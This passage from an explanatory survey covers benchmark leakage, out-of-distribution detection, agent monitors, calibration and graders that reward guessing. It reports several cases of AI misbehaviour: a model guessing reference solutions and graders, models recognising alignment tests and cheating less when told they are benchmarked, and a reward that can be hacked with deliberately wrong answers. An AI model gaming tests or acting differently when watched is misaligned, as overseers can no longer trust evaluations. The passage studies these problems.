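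To separate the two explanations, testers need a comparison that shares the difficulty but not the exposure. They could use programmers who have seen neither version, or a model whose training ended before the original tasks appeared. Then:

excess fall = fall of the tested model − fall of the unexposed comparison

Suppose the tested model's score falls from 84% to 68%, while the score of unexposed programmers falls from 80% to 70%. Greater difficulty would account for about 10 of the model's 16 points, and the other 6 would need another explanation, such as leakage. This assumes that greater difficulty lowers both scores by the same number of points, which may be false, so it is better to use several comparison groups.

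Another control is to add the same requirement to completely new tasks. If an agent uses lowercase filenames in those tasks but forgets them in the modified version of a well-known task, carelessness is an unlikely cause. The replication by Qin and colleagues includes neither kind of control. It shows that success on the original tasks does not fully carry over to the modified ones, but not how much of the drop comes from familiarity.

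### When familiar and unfamiliar scores move together

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and found little sign that years of competition had fitted the models to the old test set.

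*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to many models and datasets. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on familiar data, and with suitably rescaled axes, most models fell close to a straight line. A test on familiar data can therefore rank models correctly even though it overstates how well each will do on unfamiliar data.

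Camelyon17 was one of the exceptions, and so were some artificial changes to images, such as added noise. Teney, Lin and colleagues later found real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. This can happen when a model gains its last few points of accuracy from details found only at the training hospitals. A developer who picks the model with the highest score on familiar data would then pick one of the worst for a new hospital. Nobody can tell from familiar data alone whether the usual pattern will hold.

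The pattern also helps to show which models deserve a closer look. These are six of the models that Cognition tested on both versions of FrontierCode:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
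| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Five of the six stay in the same order, while SWE-2 drops from third to last. Its developers may have fitted it too closely to tasks like those in version 1.1, or it may perform poorly on larger tasks. Evaluators can't tell which from the scores, but they have a reason to read SWE-2's transcripts first.

### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

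With Camelyon17, anyone can check that data from the fifth hospital is absent from the training data. Outsiders can rarely check this for a language model trained on much of the web, so they cannot establish that a test is out of distribution for it. They can only point to reasons the test is likely to be new, such as its date, its secrecy or a deliberate change.

A test can be new in one respect and familiar in another. DeepSWE introduced new tasks, but they concern public projects, so a model may know the surrounding code well. A good result on DeepSWE is evidence that a model can handle new requests in well-known software. It is weaker evidence that the model can work with a company's private code. Once the published tasks are in training data, a good result is also weaker evidence that the model can handle new requests.

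Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a test of coding agents on private code that was licensed from companies and is not on the public internet. The best of eight combinations of model and agent software, Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code, completed 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark has only ten tasks and 640 attempts, or about 80 for each combination. The margin of error for the top score is about 11 percentage points either way if attempts at the same task are independent, and about 30 if an agent always passes or always fails a given task. The benchmark also has no matching set of public tasks, so the low score may be due more to the difficulty of the work than to unfamiliar code.

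Testers can instead test the system in another field. In July 2026, LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* compared Kimi K3's results in biology with its coding scores. The model had matched GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos on coding benchmarks, but on nearly all of LatchBio's biology benchmarks it performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6. A model can be better at coding than at biology without any leak or cheating, so the gap alone is weak evidence of either. Transcripts of 2,544 attempts add to that evidence. They show that the model spent much of its reasoning guessing the reference solution and what the test's author wanted, and that it often mentioned a "grader" even where there was none.

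### Models that recognise a test

A model that notices it is being tested may behave differently than it does in use. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including when it could gain by misbehaving.

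A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and carry on as before, so the figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. The figure also needs a comparison with ordinary work, because a model that suspected a test equally often there would have no basis for treating the two differently. The danger is greatest when suspicion is common in tests, rare in ordinary work, and changes what the model does. In Peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when told that it was in a benchmark, which shows that suspicion can change what a model does.

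Changing the hospital, the period or the wording of a task does not prevent a model from recognising a test if the new version still looks like one. Evaluators can build tests from real requests, with the original files and tools, and compare how often the model mentions being tested in these tests and in a sample of its actual work. If the two rates are similar, the test results are a better guide to how the model behaves in use, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

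## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An OOD test measures how a system copes with the unfamiliar data that testers chose, but users will also send inputs that no tester thought of. OOD detection checks inputs one at a time while the system runs:

1. An input arrives, such as a chest X-ray.
2. A program calculates a score for how unfamiliar the input looks.
3. The program compares the score with a threshold that developers set in advance.
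4. If the score is below the threshold, the system answers as usual. Otherwise it abstains, and either gives no answer, switches to a simpler procedure or calls a person.

The best response to an alarm depends on the setting. A radiologist can read a rejected scan an hour later, but a vision system used to land an aircraft needs an automatic fallback because there may be no time for a person to step in.

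### Scores of unfamiliarity

Most scores need only a trained classifier. For an input x, the classifier calculates an output f(c) for each class c and turns the outputs into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(f(c)) / Σ exp(f(i)), summed over all classes i

The layer before these outputs holds a list of numbers, z, which are the network's internal features. In the table, a higher score always means a less familiar input:

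| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 1 − largest p(c) | No class stands out |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(f(i)) | All class outputs are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | Smallest value over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | The features are far from every class average μ_c |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance from z to the k-th closest training example | Few training examples have similar features |
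| Ensemble disagreement | Average KL divergence of each model's probabilities from the ensemble's mean | Separately trained models give different answers |

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a classifier's highest class probability as a baseline score for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Taken directly, this probability is a poor measure of confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. However, real digits usually got even higher probabilities, so the score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

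Energy keeps information that is lost when a network's outputs are converted to probabilities. Outputs of 12 and 4 for two classes give the same probabilities as outputs of 9 and 1, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the outputs. The energies are about −12 and −9, so the second input looks less familiar. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. The top probability was almost the same for a CIFAR-10 photo (1.00) and a photo of a house number (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

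The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix S to account for how much each feature normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 2, but 16 when it is 0.5. The method assumes that each class's features follow a bell curve. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that it failed, which is one reason to use distances to training examples instead.

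An ensemble can distinguish an ambiguous input from one on which its models disagree. If two models each give "cat" and "dog" 50%, the disagreement is zero. If one gives "cat" 95% and the other gives "dog" 95%, the average is still 50% each, but the disagreement is about 0.49. But the models can also agree on an input unlike their training data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), models trained on digits agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

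### How researchers measure a detector

The usual measure is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95. Its name is confusing because the "positives" are the familiar inputs. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of novel inputs that it also accepts. A detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs and 60% of novel ones therefore has an FPR@95 of 40%.

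Sun and colleagues compared four of the scores on one CIFAR-10 network, using five sets of foreign images:

| Score | Average FPR@95 | Best set | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 57.7% | 45.2% | 66.5% |
| Energy | 38.0% | 10.2% | 55.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 6.0% | 83.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 29.2% | 18.5% | 47.8% |

Energy and Mahalanobis distance perform almost equally well on average, but the results for Mahalanobis distance vary far more between sets of foreign images. It missed 6% of the images in its best set and 83.5% in another, so a developer who had tried it only on the best set would have expected far too few misses.

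FPR@95 does not show how many alarms will be correct, because that depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel. The detector that catches 60% of them raises 60 correct alarms. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which adds 495 false ones. Of the 555 alarms, only 11% are correct, and 40 novel inputs get through. The same detector does much better or worse at other rates of novelty:

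| Novel inputs per 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | about 500 | 1% |
| 100 | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 57% |

AUROC also hides this problem. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width, this detector's AUROC is about 0.91, which is excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale. Staff may start to ignore the alarms if they find that nine in ten are false.

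### Foreign images that look more likely than familiar ones

A generative model learns the probability density of its training images, so another approach is to flag any image to which the model gives a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail completely. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per dimension it needed to encode new images, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. It needed 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for house numbers, a type of image absent from its training data. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods.

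A type of input can have high probability density and still be rare. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but in practice nobody will ever see it, because almost all the probability lies in the vast number of sequences with about 900 heads. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) applies similar reasoning to images. Its method accepts an image only if the likelihood is high and the region around the image holds a reasonable share of the total probability.

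*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that many kinds of network still give higher density to visually simple images. Even within CIFAR-10, pictures with smooth backgrounds rank highest.

### Novel inputs that resemble familiar ones

Researchers call novel inputs near-OOD if they resemble the training data and far-OOD if they are very different. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect because a classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

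Li and colleagues argue that such errors are irreducible. They trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, though a real detector could not have the novel ones in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets. They also argue that larger models, ensembles and training on example outliers do not solve the basic problem, because the scores still measure uncertainty about the class or distance between features, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A cat-and-dog classifier may be uncertain about a blurred photo of a cat, which is a familiar subject, and may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog.

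### Tuning on the wrong outliers

Developers can set a detector's threshold using familiar data alone, for example so that 95% of them pass. This keeps false alarms at about 5% as long as the familiar data stay the same, but it doesn't determine what share of novel inputs the detector will catch. To improve that share, developers often tune the detector on sample outliers, and the result depends on the outliers they choose. If the developers of a chest X-ray system tune it to reject holiday photos, they learn little about whether it will reject X-rays of children.

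Liu, Owens and colleagues fine-tuned their network using a large collection of web images as outliers, which lowered the average FPR@95 from 33.0% to 3.3%. The test sets were also ordinary images, so this gain may not carry over to medical scans. Li and colleagues found that the features that best separated one set of foreign images made detection worse on others. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that developers originally tuned most methods on natural images, so they had to be retuned for each benchmark in its comparison.

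A threshold chosen for one setting can also work poorly in another. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), robot failure detectors calibrated only in the original setting can warn too late, or not at all, when the lighting, objects or wording of instructions change.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an easy precaution, which is to leave some classes out of training and use them as novel inputs. Developers can tune the detector on some of the omitted classes and keep others for the final test. They must also fit the detector only to the familiar training data, or leakage can distort its score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets and found that the usual way of building them does not introduce this leakage.

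### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone. They considered a set of possible situations, each with one familiar and one novel distribution. They defined detection as learnable if the same algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the lowest error its available rules allow in every situation.

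If the set includes all possible situations, detection is not learnable with any class of rules that offers more than one way to divide inputs into familiar and novel. This is because the distributions of familiar and novel inputs can overlap. When the same input could come from either one, the best decision depends on how common novel inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that.

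Excluding overlap is not always enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still unlearnable if all of these conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one available rule would flag it.
- The class of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility.
- There is no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a rule can accept.

They also prove that, for fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value. Detection is also learnable when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to AUROC.

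Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can vary between situations. A lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs was still not enough to guarantee that detection was learnable. Detection became learnable if a fixed minimum distance separated the two, or if they did not overlap and either distribution had a sufficiently smooth density. Under the theorems, a detector can therefore work well on a particular task, but its developers have to assume something about how novel inputs will differ from familiar ones.

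### Results on recent image benchmarks

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors with eight classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For the most accurate classifier, they report the best detector on each set of foreign images:

| Foreign images | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
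| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic, because a developer would have to choose a detector without knowing which would work best on future inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared about 40 methods and found that none was best overall and that rankings changed between datasets. Some of the older datasets also contain images of ImageNet classes by mistake, so a detector is penalised for correctly accepting them.

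Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images that ImageNet's creators had wrongly assigned to one of its classes. One example is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Because these images had already misled people, 65% is closer to a worst case than to an average.

The same study's results for models trained to match images with text give some reason to be less pessimistic than Li and colleagues. A detector can give such a model the names of things outside the 1,000 classes and flag an image that matches those names better than the class names. When a language model supplied names that were similar to each class but not among the 1,000, the best FPR@95 was about 51%. It fell to 6.0% with the correct names, which no real detector would have. These models therefore contain most of the necessary information, and the difficulty is knowing which names to check. However, their training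 data may have included the supposedly novel objects.

### Language models and agents

A language model generating text doesn't choose from a short list of classes, so researchers often use perplexity as the score. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, and is high when the text is hard to predict. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it as a substitute for checking the training data. Classifiers that use a model's internal state to judge whether a statement is true became less accurate as perplexity rose.

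Many detectors assume that the model is a classifier, so researchers have to adapt them to text. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a method that uses information about each token, and reports that it can improve detection in summarisation and translation. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each next token as a classification, so that it can reuse scores developed for classifiers. It uses these scores to detect hallucinations, or made-up statements, in reasoning tasks, and reports strong accuracy from a single answer.

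An agent's sequence of actions may be abnormal even when each input looks normal. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each step and halts the agent before the next one if it finds an anomaly. General-purpose language models did poorly at this task, and a specially trained model did better. The check also has to be fast enough to finish before the agent acts. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 in 32 milliseconds, while language-model judges scored up to 0.95 but took 556 to 734 milliseconds.

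The anomalies in both studies were artificial. TrajAD created its anomalies by altering correct sequences, and real failures may look different. F1 also depends on how common anomalies are, so the same monitor would score lower where they are rare. In tests on simulated control tasks, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found that the best of eight detectors depended on the type of anomaly, and that the best one for changes in the simulated physics was slow to respond.

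### Novelty is not the same as error

A system may handle a new input well and a familiar one badly. On Camelyon17, the standard network correctly classified 70.3% of images from the unfamiliar hospital, so a detector that rejected them all would have discarded mostly correct answers.

Familiar inputs can also account for most of the errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 4% of 9,900 familiar inputs and 30% of 100 novel ones, which makes 396 errors and 30 errors respectively. A perfect novelty detector would catch only 30 of the 426 errors, or 7%, and 70 of its 100 alarms would be on inputs the model got right.

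*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore proposes detecting inputs outside a model's scope, which it defines as the set of inputs on which the model is correct. An ideal monitor would flag every input outside that set, whether or not it is novel. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also describes out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

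The objection is right about measurement, because a detector that finds novel inputs well may prevent few mistakes. It is weaker when an input belongs to a class the model never learned, since every answer the model can give is then wrong. Developers also need examples of errors to test an error monitor, and they cannot collect these for situations they have not foreseen. A novelty alarm is useful even when the model's answer is right, because it warns staff that the system's test results may not apply.

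The two kinds of check can work together. In robotics, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combined a Mahalanobis score for unfamiliar states with a second failure detector. The two detectors caught different failures, and the combination often did better than methods that needed much more computation.

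## Checking whether a model's confidence is justified

A novelty alarm marks an input as unusual but does not estimate how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. Many models attach such an estimate to every answer, in the form of a confidence between 0 and 1. A model is calibrated if these numbers match its results, so that a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

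For example, out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right.

### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For N answers, with n_b of them in bin b,

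ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.9 confidence and gets 75 right, then gives 100 with 0.6 confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

The choice of bins can change the expected calibration error (ECE). If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and 100 with a confidence of 0.9, and 75 of each are right, it is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the second. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.15. With all 200 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. Very small bins can make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated, because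 the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance. With ten answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.7 would have an average ECE of about 0.11.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The table compares the original example with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same 200 answers, 135 of which are right:

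| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first group, 0.6 for the second | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 0.675 for every answer | 0 | 0.219 |
| 0.75 for the first group, 0.6 for the second | 0 | 0.214 |

In the second row, the model always gives the base rate, the overall share of right answers, as its confidence. This makes it perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Similarly, a hospital model could give every patient the same 2% risk of death and be right on average. The Brier score is best in the third row, where the confidences are calibrated and separate the stronger group from the weaker one. AUROC measures only the separation, so it would be the same for the first and third rows.

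Medical researchers often use the calibration slope and intercept instead. They fit a line to the log odds, where the log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)):

log odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log odds of the prediction

A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. In the original example, the slope is 0.39 and the intercept is 0.25. To pass the calibration check in LeakBench, the clinical benchmark by Bao and colleagues, a model needs a slope between 0.80 and 1.25, among other conditions.

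### Temperature scaling

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that large image classifiers were accurate but overconfident. They suggest that training is partly responsible. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident about them, and this confidence carries over to new images, which it misclassifies more often.

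Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, works as follows:

1. Developers freeze the trained network.
2. They run it on labelled validation data that it did not train on.
3. They divide all the class outputs by one number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities.
4. They choose the T that gives the lowest loss on the validation data.

A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With two classes, T = 2 turns 90% into 75% and 60% into 55%. The most likely class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. But a single T cannot correct every pattern of errors. In the earlier example, T = 2 would correct the confidence of the answers at 90% but make those at 60% underconfident.

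For a 110-layer network trained on small photos in 100 classes, the method cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters raised the ECE to 0.255 because it fitted the small validation set too closely.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, which includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A common version has four steps:

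1. Developers set aside n labelled calibration examples that the model did not train on.
2. They score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so a high score means a poor prediction.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α and find q, the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For each new input, the system returns every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

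With 99 calibration examples and an α of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the system returns every class with a probability of at least 0.3. For an X-ray with probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.35 for heart failure and 0.10 for neither, it returns both diseases.

The method comes with a coverage guarantee:

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, and the set leaves out the right answer only if that score is among the ten highest. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces large sets, which can include too many diseases to help a doctor.

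The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all patients, so it would hold even if coverage were 95% for nine tenths of them and 45% for the rest. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, and with only 99 examples, the coverage a hospital actually gets will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

The guarantee fails when calibration examples leak into the training data, because the model will usually give their correct classes very high probabilities, which makes q too small. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.8 for 90% of the leaked examples, but for only 75% of new patients. The sets will then contain the right answer for 75% of new patients instead of 90%. Temperature scaling has the same weakness, since a T fitted to training examples will leave the model overconfident.

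### When the data shift

Both methods learn a correction from past cases, so they become less reliable when new cases come from a different source. For example, a sepsis model calibrated at one hospital will overstate the risk at another where sepsis is rarer, and calibration error measured at the first hospital will not reflect this.

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared several methods on images they had distorted by increasing amounts. Every method's calibration worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling did well on the original images, but on heavily distorted ones it was less reliable than an ensemble of separately trained networks. The robot failure detectors in the 2026 study SAFECAST, described earlier, have a similar weakness.

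As with accuracy, reweighting the calibration examples can correct for covariate shift, but concept shift calls for newly labelled cases.

### Three kinds of confidence in language models

A classifier gives a probability for each class, but a language model can express the same answer in many ways. Researchers therefore use several measures of its confidence:

| Measure | How to obtain it | Main difficulty |
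|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Depends on the length and wording |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Depends on how the question is phrased |
| Agreement between samples | Ask the same question many times and count the answers with the same meaning | Takes many answers |

If every token has a probability of 90%, a four-token answer has a probability of 66% and a 20-token answer only 12%. Taking the fourth root of the first and the 20th root of the second gives 90% for both. That corrects for length, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" still count as different answers.

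Measuring confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agree avoids this problem. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this measure on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them for this.

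Their explanation is that pre-training removes easily corrected errors. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% right. Lowering the probability of its favoured answers would reduce its loss, so training should make that change. This works only if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. That is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, and base models that reasoned step by step were indeed less reliably calibrated.

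Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can be calibrated on one measure and not on another. Users mostly see only the text, so the stated confidence matters more to them than the token probabilities.

### How post-training affects calibration

Post-training often makes calibration worse. In an early example that OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, whatever the style of answer.

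Reward models may be one cause of overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models often gave higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they were right. Training a model against such scores teaches it to sound confident. The conversational format may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

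A reward based only on whether the answer is right does not correct overconfidence, because the model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models.

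The mathematics explains the difference. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states a confidence p, the expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence p equals q, the true probability that the answer is right, so the best policy is to state the true probability. However, if the reward consisted only of this penalty, a model could hack it by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which receives no penalty. Adding one point for a right answer solves this problem. The expected reward with an honest p is then q², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

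Even a well-designed reward can reinforce only what a model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidences often cluster in a narrow range, so models rarely produce other values during reinforcement learning. The paper's remedy, fine-tuning the model first on confidence targets taken from the model's own sampled answers, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

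Buyers can rarely check how post-training has affected a particular model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public documents for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They describe this as an illustration rather than a complete survey.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. They examined ten popular benchmarks, of which nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

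Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability c of being right then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of −1, so it is better to abstain.

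The argument shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much of the guessing in current models is due to such grading. Better grading would not remove every cause of false answers either. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must make errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, but then it no longer matches the distribution of its training text.

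An incentive to guess is different from an incentive to be overconfident. Under ordinary grading, a model could guess, state a confidence of 10% and lose no points.

### What guessing rates measure

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions. In the original version of its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, models answered 6,000 questions on 42 topics without web access. The instructions told them to answer only if they were confident. Another language model then graded each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The firm calls the following figure the hallucination rate:

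guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the questions in October, removing those that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The approximate figures follow from the published net scores, which are the percentage right minus the percentage wrong:

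| Model | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a wrong answer, but it also gives fewer right ones than Claude Opus 5.5. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right. These figures imply that it gets about 12% wrong, so even the model with the best net score guesses on about 57% of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

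The guessing rate is not a calibration measure, because it does not use the model's confidence, although Jackson and colleagues say that their benchmark measures "knowledge calibration". Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines the other 25. It would be calibrated on its 75 answers if it stated 67% confidence in each, and badly overconfident if it stated 99%, but its guessing rate would be 50% in both cases. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero.

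Even a perfectly calibrated model has a guessing rate above zero if it sometimes answers when it is unsure. If its confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and it answers only when they exceed 0.5, it gets 37.5% of all questions right, gets 12.5% wrong and leaves 50% unanswered, for a guessing rate of 20% (12.5 / 62.5).

Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% the same day. The same model's rate was 50% on the updated Artificial Analysis test.

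### What calibration shows about leakage and reward hacking

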